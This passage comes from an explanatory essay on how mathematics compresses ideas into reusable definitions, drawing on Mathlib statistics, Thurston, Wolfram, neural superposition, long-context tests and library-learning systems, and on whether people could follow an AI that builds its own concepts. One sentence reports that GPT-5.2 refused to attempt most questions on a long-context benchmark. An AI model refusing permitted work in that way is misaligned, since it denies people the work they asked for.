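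Real proofs rarely come close to the extreme cases. Aryal examined about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib and found that 74% of the intermediate claims inside them were used only once, so they helped to organise the proof but did not shorten it. Reusing repeated pieces could halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs. A few proofs had hundreds of nested claims, and writing those claims out in full at every use would make the proofs 2^300 to 2^450 times longer. Aryal also replaced the lemmas that each project had proved for itself with their full proofs, which only about doubled the length of the median Mathlib project. The savings at any one level are modest, and the enormous totals come from stacking many levels.

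### Compression in the mind

Once someone defines a name in a library, the computer can use it as a primitive, but a person has to learn to do so. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, described almost exactly this kind of learning in *Mathematical Education* (1990). He wrote that someone may struggle through an idea step by step, from several directions, and then see it as a whole. There is often "a tremendous mental compression", after which the person can recall the idea quickly and use it as "just one step in some other mental process".

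Thurston gave an example from when he was about ten. He realised that the answer to 134 divided by 29 is 134/29. Until then, "134 divided by 29" had meant a tedious calculation, but 134/29 was an object he could use without doing the division. He excitedly told his father, who saw only two ways of writing the same thing.

The saving in symbols here is tiny, so mental compression may not be the same thing as shortening a text. *The human brain and mathematics* (2021) suggests that Thurston's compression is more than the removal of repetition, and that the brain more likely forms new "mental units" by some other process. George Miller's volunteers knew a code that shortened strings of binary digits, but they had not yet compressed the digits mentally because they could not use the code automatically.

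Compression also makes mathematics harder to explain to anyone who has not gone through the same process. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston wrote that an expert can often explain a major new proof to another expert in the same subfield within minutes, but that the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and fills a paper of 15 or 20 pages that takes hours or days to read. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain parts of one of his proofs to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow. The reverse was true of other parts. Each group had basic concepts that the other lacked, although they were all professional mathematicians.

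Thurston pointed out that the name "manifold" replaces a long condition about coordinates and ten determinants, so people can refer to the idea without describing it each time. But he also warned, in the 1990 article, that mathematics is a "tall" subject in which nobody can build a layer before the ones beneath it are in place. He wrote that many calculus students still add fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms. Even a short line of algebra is hard for these students.

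Thurston's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he was an unusual case. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, described him as a mathematician of "extraordinary power" and said he should be careful about extrapolating from himself to others. They were discussing how much rigour mathematicians need, but the same caution applies here, because other people may compress ideas more slowly or into different units.

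### Why the steps stay short

Mathlib's nearly constant wrapped length gives some reason to hope that people could follow a superintelligence. If each new idea is only about a hundred tokens away from the ideas it builds on, a person with enough time could reach any idea, however advanced. But this assumes that the steps are short because of the nature of mathematics. People wrote Mathlib for other people to read, so the steps may be short because its readers couldn't follow longer ones.

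A short step may also be hard to understand. A Lean proof can call a tactic, a small program that searches for part of the proof, and Aksenov and colleagues counted each call as a single token however much work the program did. One of Aryal's examples is a proof in Mathlib that the Cartan matrix of E₈, a table of numbers, has determinant 1. With its intermediate claims removed, the proof has 561,653 steps, many of them copies that a tactic produced. A token count also doesn't show how many things a reader must relate at once. Graeme Halford's participants could not cope with five interacting variables, which fit easily into a hundred tokens. The constant figure is a median, so it would hardly change if a few indispensable steps were enormously long.

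There is good evidence that readers have shaped the library. Aryal notes that Mathlib's contributors review, shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them. Aksenov and colleagues call their flat line "not surprising", because people split long definitions into parts. Li and colleagues found that some items are used by tens of thousands of others, while the number of earlier results used by any one proof stays bounded. They attribute this to the limits of human thought but did not test that explanation. The library is also a selective sample, because contributors mostly formalise mathematics that people already understand. A result that could not be broken into manageable steps would probably not be there.

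The opposing argument is that every mind has to compress. Barkeshli and colleagues say that even AI agents a billion times faster than people could do nothing with a proof of 10^100 steps, and would have to keep to the parts of mathematics where definitions help. This seems right, but it doesn't determine how long each definition would be. If someone names every power of ten, each new name stands for ten of the previous one, and if she names only the powers of a thousand, each stands for a thousand. The length of a definition is constant in both cases, but it is a hundred times greater in the second. Mathematics may therefore explain why definition length stays constant without explaining why it is about a hundred tokens.

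A larger mind might not take longer steps. More working memory could let it use longer definitions and fewer names, but more long-term memory could let it learn a vocabulary so large that every expression became shorter. Its definitions might then be very short and still be useless to a person, who could not learn enough of the words. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different abstractions useful. They imagine a superhuman mathematician that is satisfied with two pages on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which originally took more than a hundred.

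Two tests could help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues suggest comparing Mathlib with the libraries of other proof assistants. That would show which features come from Lean and its community, but people wrote those libraries too. The other test is to compare subjects within Mathlib. Barkeshli and colleagues observe that analysis is harder than algebra to divide into reusable lemmas. If the typical step is much longer in analysis than in algebra, the subject matter must affect its length, because both subjects have the same reviewers.

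A computer could also search for the set of names, of a fixed size, that makes the whole library shortest. Aksenov and colleagues pose this as an open problem. If the best half a million names also gave steps of about a hundred tokens, there would be less reason to attribute that length to human readers.

The most direct test would be a library built by a machine that had never seen a human proof and had no reason to make its work readable. If its definitions were about as long as Mathlib's, that would be strong evidence that steps of this size come from mathematics itself. If they ran to thousands of tokens, or used a vocabulary of billions of names, people might not be able to follow them. Existing large collections of AI-written proofs cannot settle the question, because the systems that wrote them learned from human mathematics and most of the proofs build on Mathlib.

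## What a larger mind could take in at once

A larger mind could know more primitives than a person does and hold more of them in mind at once. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who designed the programming language Wolfram Language, expects both. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (Wolfram, 2025), he asks what would change if a brain kept its basic design but had 100 trillion neurons instead of about 100 billion.

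### Shortcuts through a complicated world

Someone can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, or multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. The second method skips nearly all the steps. Wolfram believes many processes have no such shortcut, so the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility.

Wolfram's best-known example is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with a row of white squares that has one black square in the middle. The colour of each square in the next row depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. If the square above or its right-hand neighbour is black, the new square has the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, it has the same colour as the left-hand neighbour. The colours down the middle column soon look random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize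 for settling whether finding the *n*th colour in that column always takes at least about *n* steps.

No mind, however large, could predict an irreducible process in full without running it. But Wolfram argues that every such process also has endless simpler features, which he calls pockets of reducibility, that a mind can predict without running the whole process. For example, nobody can work out where each molecule of air in a room will be in a minute, but we can predict that the pressure will be about the same. On his account, brains find the pockets that matter to them and form concepts from them, and a larger brain could hold more of these concepts in mind. It might also control more things at once. People learned to fly helicopters by hand, but they never managed quadcopters, which have four rotors, until computers took over most of the control.

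A larger brain might also use more words. Wolfram notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and asks whether the size of our brains sets that number. With millions of words, people would need less nested grammar, because one word could replace a whole phrase, as the German *übermorgen* replaces "the day after tomorrow". As with technical jargon, speech would be faster but more rigid, and it would take longer to learn.

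The figure of 30,000 words is poor evidence of a limit on storage. A chess master knows perhaps 50,000 patterns of pieces as well as the words of at least one language. Wolfram himself points out that people could name every pattern of clouds but have never felt the need. Vocabulary size may depend more on what people want to discuss and how long they are willing to spend learning than on how much their brains can hold.

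Wolfram's evidence about abstraction comes from watching people learn his programming language. One of its commands, NestList, applies any operation repeatedly, so that doubling turns 1 into the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Users typically spend months or years on specific cases before they start to use such general commands, often suddenly, and they can normally move up only one level of abstraction at a time. Wolfram thinks a bigger brain might speed this up by remembering more cases.

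Wolfram finds that most higher abstractions don't feel "structurally different" once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning still work. This supports Damien Sullivan's view that people could understand what they could never have invented. However, Wolfram can report only on abstractions he managed to understand, and any that differ in kind might be the ones he never grasped. He expects that a larger mind could give us a rough, simplified account of its thoughts, but he compares us to a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

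### Connections between distant fields

Wolfram thinks larger minds could go fundamentally beyond us by making what he calls "grand analogies", such as applying an idea from relativity to biological evolution. Someone has to know both fields to notice the connection, and there is now far too much knowledge for one human brain to hold.

In a modest example from 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial later gave his idea some support.

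A mind that had read everything could find many such links. But anyone can follow Swanson's reasoning in a minute, so in Yudkowsky's terms it is obvious in retrospect. A mind that knew more fields than people do could make far more discoveries, even if people could understand each one. Following a harder analogy might require understanding two difficult subjects in depth, so explaining it could take years.

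### The number of possible relations

Yudkowsky imagined a mind that perceived all human knowledge "in a single flash". If that means seeing how everything relates to everything else, the number of relations quickly becomes enormous. A million concepts form about half a trillion pairs, and larger groups are much more numerous:

| Size of group | Number of groups | Time to check them at a billion per second | Storage for one yes-or-no answer each |
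|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 × 10^11 | 8 minutes | 62 gigabytes |
| Three | 1.7 × 10^17 | 5 years | 21,000 terabytes |
| Four | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.3 million years | 5 billion terabytes |

A laptop could store an answer for every pair, and a large data centre could store one for every triple. No ordinary data centre could store one for every group of four, which is only about as many variables as people can relate at once, so even a vast mind would have to choose which relations to represent.

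The number of relations makes them look harder to take in than they are, because one rule can cover many relations. A city of a million people contains half a trillion pairs whose heights could be compared, but anyone with a list of the million heights can work out any of those comparisons. A mind needs to store a relation separately only if no rule predicts it.

Most groups of concepts also have no interesting relation. In the Mathlib snapshots used for *TheoremGraph*'s count, only about one pair of items in 6,600 has a direct link. Barkeshli and colleagues say that science can progress because it is largely modular, which lets people study one thing while ignoring most others. When Galileo rolled balls down ramps to study falling, he could safely ignore air resistance.

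A mind could therefore know every concept, remember the important connections and work out others when it needed them. But it would not grasp everything at once, so it would still have to decide what to think about, and it could miss an important connection between two things it knew perfectly well.

### Concepts inside neural networks

Artificial neural networks give some idea of how many concepts a mind can store. Wolfram says that today's networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name in any human language. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic looked for such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, by training a second network to break its activity into separate features. The largest version of the second network had room for 34 million features, about 12 million of which were active in the researchers' sample. The list was probably incomplete,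 since the model could name every London borough but only about 60% of them had features. There may also be no single correct number, because a larger second network often splits one feature into several finer ones.

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. The activity of 10,000 neurons is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Such a space has only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can give each concept one of these directions. Researchers call this superposition, and the number of concepts it allows can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

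Superposition works only when few concepts are active at once, because each active concept adds a little noise to all the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states the exponential result for a fixed limit on the number of active concepts. If the directions are random and *k* concepts are active in a space of *m* dimensions, the typical noise is about √(k/m) times as strong as a real signal. In 10,000 dimensions, the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal when 100 concepts are active, and equally strong when 10,000 are. If a network activated all its concepts at once, they could therefore no longer be distinguished from the noise.

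Computing with concepts also takes many more neurons than representing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs, a network with *n* neurons can compute at most a constant times n²/log n features. Doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of concepts a network could represent, but raises this limit on computation by less than a factor of four.

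*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes, for every pair of *m* concepts, whether both are present, with small errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the layer needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, or roughly 10,000 for a million concepts. A million concepts form about half a trillion pairs, and by Adler and Shavit's formula, computing that many features should take about four million neurons, so the two results seem at first to contradict each other.

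*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that the two results concern different tasks. Hänni's group designed a network for one fixed task that treats all pairs alike. Adler and Shavit considered networks that someone could set up for any list of pairs, so the parameters also have to record which list it is. A network can compute half a trillion relations with relatively few parameters if they all follow one rule, but it needs many more if each relation is a separate fact.

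### Finding facts and combining them

A language model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can use directly while it produces an answer. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, or roughly 750,000 words. That is longer than *War and Peace*, whereas people can hold only three to five chunks of information in mind at once. The comparison overstates the model's advantage, because having text available, like having a book open, is not the same as having all its ideas in mind.

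Models can now find things in this much text reliably. In one test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the model scored 96.3% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Following a chain of connections is harder. The GraphWalks test fills the model's context window with links between random labels. The model has to list every label that points directly to a given one, or start from one label and work outwards through several links. According to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own account, Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links but 79.4 on the outward search with a million tokens.

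*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares tasks by how the work grows with the length of the text. Finding one fact requires only that fact, however long the text is. Finding the most common category in a list requires every entry, so doubling the list doubles the work. Some questions depend on every pair of entries, so for them doubling the list quadruples the work.

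GPT-5 was good at finding a single fact. When it had to use nearly every entry in a text of 131,000 tokens, it scored 44%. On questions about pairs, it scored 0.1 out of 100, although the text was only 32,000 tokens long, about an eighth of its context window.

Zhang's group then kept the text outside the window and let GPT-5 write programs that cut it into pieces, sent the pieces to a smaller model and combined the answers. The score on pairs rose to 58, and to 76 when the smaller model could also divide its pieces. Some of the original failure may have come from the length of the answers, which were long lists that a model had to assemble from separate calls. Even so, GPT-5 did much better when it chose what to look at than when the whole text was in its window.

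A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares every token with every earlier one. For a million tokens, that makes about half a trillion comparisons in each layer, as many as there are pairs among a million concepts. But each comparison only determines how much one token draws on another, which is much less than working out how two facts are related. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2023 that a single layer of this kind can efficiently detect certain matching pairs in a list, but has to grow with the length of the list to detect certain matching triples. They thought tasks like the one with triples were rare in practice.

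*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions about every entry in a long input. Each step was easy, such as deciding which category a line belonged to, but the model had to combine hundreds or thousands of these decisions. Most models scored below 50% when the input was 128,000 tokens long. Giving four of them the correct category for every line raised their scores by only about 1 to 11 points, so most of the difficulty was in finding and combining the relevant lines.

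Some low scores had other causes. With 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5 because it refused to attempt most of the questions, although it was right more often when it did answer. On 45% of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance and gave no answer. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described this part of *Oolong* as a test that the best models had not saturated, but the strongest model in its experiments was GPT-5.4, so newer models may do considerably better.

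Dividing the work does not always help. Bertsch's group also asked questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, in which players digress, return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower when it had to search for relevant lines than when it read a whole episode. Nobody can tell which remarks matter without knowing the rest of the conversation, so a larger window helps with material like this.

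Developers have added ways to choose what a model keeps during very long tasks. OpenAI says models used to summarise their work when the context window filled up, which could lose details such as why an attempted repair had failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier windows. Anthropic says its model Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work. People also use written notes in this way, but far more slowly.

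### What a billionfold speed-up would buy

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that even AI agents a billion times faster than people would need definitions to keep proofs manageable. They also use a deliberately silly example to show how quickly the number of possible statements grows. Someone starts with ten statements, joins every two of them with *and*, and then does the same with the new statements. Ignoring small factors, the ten become 100, then 10,000, then 10^8, 10^16 and 10^32. In the time a person needed to reach 10^16, an agent a billion times faster could produce 10^25 statements, only a ten-millionth of the next round.

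Searching for useful abstractions has a similar problem. Barkeshli's group suggest, as a plausible guess, that finding an abstraction of size *c* in a collection of *N* items takes time proportional to N × b^c, where *b* is the effective number of options at each step. If *b* is 10, a billionfold speed-up adds only nine to the largest size an agent can reach in a given time.

Better judgement could add much more than speed. Suppose an agent has enough time to find abstractions of size 18. If it ran a billion times faster, it could reach size 27. If it instead learned to ignore bad options, so that *b* fell from 10 to about 3.2, it could reach size 36 at its original speed. Chess masters have this kind of advantage over weaker players.

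The formula's limit also applies only to a single search. An agent that has found an abstraction can name it and use it as a primitive in the next search. Many small layers can expand to something enormous, as they do in Mathlib. A faster agent could add layers faster, as long as useful abstractions remained to be found and the growing collection did not slow the search too much. The argument therefore rules out a mind that gets ahead of us by examining everything, but not one that gets thousands of layers ahead by building on its earlier abstractions.

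Speed and precision help even less with some predictions. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. If an error doubled every day, making the initial measurements a billion times more precise would extend a forecast by only about 30 days, and uncertainty at the scale of atoms limits how precise measurements can become. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but it could not predict the details very far ahead.

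Barkeshli's group are hopeful because mathematics is so large that AI agents, whose computing power will always be limited, will leave plenty of directions for people to explore. This is probably true, but those directions don't help anyone understand the parts that the agents have already explored. The agents would also have good reason to start with the most useful parts. Barkeshli's group accept that human mathematicians will always want to understand what the agents find, and they expect the bandwidth of the human mind to be the bottleneck.

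## Whether AI systems build new primitives of their own

A fast AI agent could get many layers ahead of people by naming each abstraction it finds and building on it. Computer scientists have written programs that do this on a small scale, using a method called library learning. Such a program solves some problems, finds pieces that its solutions share, names them, and uses them to solve harder problems. The large language models that now write research mathematics are far more capable than these programs, but measurements of their proofs suggest that they reuse less of their own work than human mathematicians do.

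### How DreamCoder builds a library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) describes a system that learns by writing short programs. For each task, the system gets a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as jumbled lists and the same lists sorted, and has to find a program that turns each input into its output.

DreamCoder works in cycles. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the first phase of "sleep", it compares the programs it found and adds their common pieces to its library. In the second phase, it generates random programs from the library and uses them to train a neural network to suggest which programs to try. Then it returns to the tasks with a larger library.

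Suppose one task is to double every number in a list, and another is to subtract one from every number. In one experiment, DreamCoder had no command for working through a list, so it had to build that into each solution. In words, the two programs were:

- If the list is empty, return an empty list. Otherwise, double the first number and put it in front of whatever this program returns for the rest of the list.
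- If the list is empty, return an empty list. Otherwise, subtract one from the first number and put it in front of whatever this program returns for the rest of the list.

The two solutions differ only in what they do to the first number. DreamCoder took out the part they share, left a gap for the operation and stored the result as a new function, which programmers already know as *map*. The solutions then shrink to "map double" and "map subtract-one". A later task, such as finding the length of each list in a collection, needs only "map length".

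Programs often share a piece that is hidden by how they were first written, so DreamCoder rewrites them in many equivalent forms before comparing them. One example had about 10^14 possible rewritings, and the system needed a special data structure to search them in minutes. DreamCoder adds a function to its library only if this makes the library and the rewritten programs shorter in total.

New functions can also call earlier ones. In another experiment, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used the filter to find the largest number and that function to find the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written with only its starting functions makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search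 for it would take more than 10^72 years.

The difference is so large because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If each call is a choice among ten functions, there are 10^32 programs with 32 calls. Adding 20 functions to the library gives 30 choices per call, but there are only about 24 million programs with five calls. A larger library makes each choice harder, but the neural network helps by ruling out most of the options.

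DreamCoder had ten minutes to solve each of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." It solved 3.7% of them before building a library and 79.6% afterwards. It also did better than versions that stored whole solutions as new functions without looking for pieces they had in common.

This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's perceptual transcend, since DreamCoder uses as a unit in one cycle what it had to assemble in the cycle before. But people can easily follow the results, and programmers already had most of the functions. When Ellis and colleagues gave the system numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned to add and multiply vectors. It then found a general form for inverse-square laws, which covers both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

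This is weak evidence that any mind would arrive at human concepts. The laws came from revision sheets for physics exams, and physicists had already written those laws in terms of vectors and forces. Problems from outside human textbooks might have produced a library of less familiar concepts.

### Later systems

Comparing programs in all their equivalent forms takes a lot of computing. DreamCoder needed about a year of processor time to rediscover the basic functions for working with lists. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced a faster system, Stitch, which builds up a candidate function piece by piece and drops it once it can no longer beat the best one found so far. In the paper's running example, the best function is 3 + (a × b), where *a* and *b* are inputs. Writing out the expression takes five symbols, while writing the function's name and its two inputs takes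 three, so each use saves two. Storing the definition takes five, so there is a net saving from the third use. According to *AbstractBeam* (2024), Stitch is faster because it doesn't rewrite the programs first, but this makes it miss some of the compression.

DreamCoder and Stitch both compress solutions they already have, but the best library might suit solutions nobody has found yet. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) therefore looks for the library and the solutions together, and proves that a computer can always settle some versions of this problem. According to *VeriBase* (2026), a 2023 system called LILO uses a language model to help write programs, Stitch to compress them, and automatic documentation to make the new functions easier to understand. *VeriBase* itself extends library learning to software verification, where reusable code also needs reusable theorems about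 what it does.

Language models do not automatically make good use of a library. In LEGO-Prover, a model proved theorems and stored lemmas for later use, accumulating more than 20,000 lemmas. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) analyzed the logs and found that only 1,233 of the lemmas reached the step in which the system writes its final proof, and only one of those appeared in two solutions.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, ran LEGO-Prover again with newer models and found no successful proof that reused a lemma word for word. On a sample of problems with GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and a simpler method with no library solved 23.1% when both had the same computing budget. LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% when the budgets weren't matched, but each of its attempts used about six times as much computing as the simpler method's.

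*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had more success by reviving DreamCoder's cycle of waking and sleeping. In the waking phase, the system tries to prove a set of training theorems in Lean and breaks the hard ones into smaller theorems. In the sleeping phase, it groups these by meaning, prompts a language model for general lemmas that would help with each group, and drops the lemmas it seldom uses. The system solved 104 of 154 new problems about inequalities with its library and 55 without it. A version that skipped the grouping and went through the process only once built an oversized library and solved 53, slightly fewer than with no library.

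The benefit depended on the subject. For inequalities, DreamProver used 35 of the 41 lemmas on new problems, 93 times in total. For number theory, it used only 29 of 75 lemmas, 37 times in total, so at least 21 of them were used just once. DreamProver picked useful primitives for each subject, but Zhang and colleagues say that these lemmas are typically well-known theorems.

All of these libraries are small. DreamProver keeps fewer than 100 lemmas for a subject, and DreamCoder's function for finding the *n*th largest number is four layers deep. Mathlib, by comparison, has at least dozens of layers and hundreds of thousands of items. A learned library could in principle grow that deep, but the system would then have to find the right item among a huge number, and LEGO-Prover was already bad at this with 20,000.

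### What AI-written proofs reuse

OpenAI has published a library of 524 AI-written mathematical projects. In October 2026 Aryal compared the formal proofs in a random sample of 96 of them, containing about 36,000 theorems, with those in Mathlib. Because reviewers polish Mathlib, the study also included two human research projects that aimed to prove particular results rather than build a library. It also included smaller collections of AI-written proofs, such as the sphere-packing results formalized by Gauss, a system from the company Math Inc.

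One measure was whether a proof's intermediate claims make it shorter. Aryal calculated how long each proof would be without these claims, with their proofs copied in wherever the main proof needed them. If a claim takes ten steps to prove and the main proof uses it twice, stating it separately saves ten steps and adds about three. If the main proof uses it only once, stating it separately saves nothing and adds about two steps. The intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

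Most intermediate claims in Mathlib are also used only once. But OpenAI's proofs have many more intermediate claims, and 47% contain at least one, compared with 17% of Mathlib's proofs.

Aryal also looked for repetition that a proof's author had missed. The software expanded all the intermediate claims, searched for identical pieces, and named a piece whenever that shortened the proof. This gives an estimate of how much compression was available, measured in bits, with each halving of the proof's length counting as one bit. The "realised" share is the part of that compression achieved by the author's own claims, excluding any that only added length. If the software shortens a fully expanded proof from 800 steps to 200, and the author's claims shorten it to 400, the author has realised one bit out of two, or 50%.

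| Collection | Proofs longer with their claims | Compression realised | Compression realised in proofs with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing (AI-written) | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The last column excludes proofs that use Lean's automated tactics, because these can add many repetitive steps that the author has no way to name. OpenAI's proofs call such tactics 21% of the time and Mathlib's only 4%, so the full comparison partly reflects a difference in tools. Excluding these proofs narrows the gap but does not close it. Length does not explain the gap either, because Mathlib realised more than OpenAI at every size from 30 steps up.

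In a separate comparison, Aryal erased the names from the proofs and counted how often each kind of step occurred. The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of it. Counting each use of automation as a single step reduced the ratio to 3.7. Differences in subject, which this comparison did not control for, may explain some of the remaining gap.

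Several first impressions turned out to be wrong:

- OpenAI's proofs looked much longer than Mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps per theorem against 18.5, but this was mostly because they call more automation.
- They also looked slightly more compressible by means of their own claims, and that difference disappeared in proofs without automation.
- In the first 67 projects, OpenAI seemed to save more than Mathlib by reusing whole lemmas within a project. With 94 projects, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

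The study's software also had errors. One check used a theorem about how proofs grow when their intermediate claims are removed. More than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs seemed to violate the theorem, which is impossible. Aryal traced the apparent violations to mistakes in the code and fixed them.

The waste is smaller than the percentages suggest. Naming every worthwhile repeat would shorten Mathlib's fully expanded proofs by about 3% on average and OpenAI's by about 8%. The claims in OpenAI's proofs saved slightly more than those in Mathlib's (0.035 bits per proof against 0.029), but this was a smaller share of the possible saving because OpenAI's proofs contain more repetition. Removing the rest of that repetition would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 5%, so it can explain very little of why people find AI-written proofs hard to read.

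However, the measure counts two pieces as the same only if they are identical. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general terms and apply it to different cases. If a proof used three separate arguments for the primes 5, 7 and 11 when one argument would cover every prime, the measure might not detect the repetition.

Citations provide some evidence about this wider kind of reuse. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, with the option of citing any earlier proposition. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in Thomas Heath's standard English translation. When the models cited earlier propositions, they tended to go further back than Euclid had. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground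 up".

Part of the difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid left many obvious steps without a citation. About two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs followed the same route as Euclid's and differed only in how much detail they cited. GPT-6 Astra took a different route from Euclid in 161 proofs, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 34.

Even so, both studies fit poorly with a mind that thinks in larger units than people do. Such a mind would probably write proofs in a few big steps, or in terms nobody else had learned. The proofs in these studies tend to spell out small steps where a human author would use an established result. This is part of why they are hard to read, but a patient reader can work through them.

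### The proof and the thinking behind it

A written proof may look nothing like the reasoning that produced it. A chess master explaining a move to a beginner will go through one variation after another, even if he saw the move at once. A language model might likewise recognise a whole argument as a unit and then write out every step because Lean requires it. Repeating a step takes very little computation, and if training rewards any proof that Lean accepts, it doesn't encourage the model to remove the repetition.

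Aryal measured finished proofs, so the results do not show which units the models used to find them. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet, and check whether any features represent mathematical ideas that have no name. Until someone does this, the possibility of hidden concepts weakens the evidence against larger units but is not evidence that the models have such units.

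Developers could also train models to write shorter proofs. Aryal cites a 2025 system called ProofOptimizer, which learned to simplify proofs and more than halved their length on competition problems. DreamProver's proofs were about half as long as those of the best earlier system, which had no library. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-f, an early OpenAI prover, found 23 proofs that were shorter than the existing ones and were accepted into the main library of the Metamath proof checker. The repetitive style therefore probably results from how developers train today's models, and it could soon disappear. But the shorter proofs might not be easier for people to follow if they relied on a huge number of the model's own lemmas.

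### New definitions

Finding a shorter proof is a much smaller achievement than finding a concept that changes how mathematicians think. Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for an AI system that discovers mathematics on its own. One is that it proposes new definitions. It should also identify a few of its proposals as especially interesting and explain why, which could include how much each one compresses the system's existing mathematical knowledge.

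*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) tested this with a known concept, the Euler characteristic. For a solid such as a cube, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, or 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square pyramid also gives 2, because it has 5 corners, 8 edges and 5 faces. Leonhard Euler noticed this pattern in the eighteenth century. A group of AI agents had to formulate two definitions of the Euler characteristic and relate them to each other, starting from data and elementary knowledge, and they succeeded.

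AI systems have also produced ideas that were new to specialists. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that the proof introduced a surprising construction that experts had missed. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked and simplified the proof. *Nature* reported that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another of Erdős's problems with a strategy that surprised specialists.

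A construction or strategy becomes a primitive when mathematicians name it and use it in other proofs without going back through the details. This can take decades. Évariste Galois used groups to study equations around 1830, but mathematicians did not settle on the modern abstract definition until the 1880s. So it is too early to judge the AI-generated ideas of 2026 by whether they have become standard definitions.

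This ability is also hard to test. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which sets AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions, has no concrete proposal for measuring whether they can produce useful definitions. Jiang and colleagues name concept generation as one of five priorities for future research. One possible measure, which anyone could count in a formal library, is how often other people's proofs use a definition that an AI system introduced. But that count would take years to build up, whereas Lean can check immediately whether a proof is correct. Developers can therefore train models to prove theorems much more easily than to find good definitions.

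## Whether some ideas are closed to human minds

If an AI system built its own concepts, people might be unable to learn some of them however long they tried. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a truth if it cannot form the concepts that the truth requires. Most philosophers who have debated it were thinking about old puzzles such as consciousness and free will, but much of what they say also applies to concepts built by AI.

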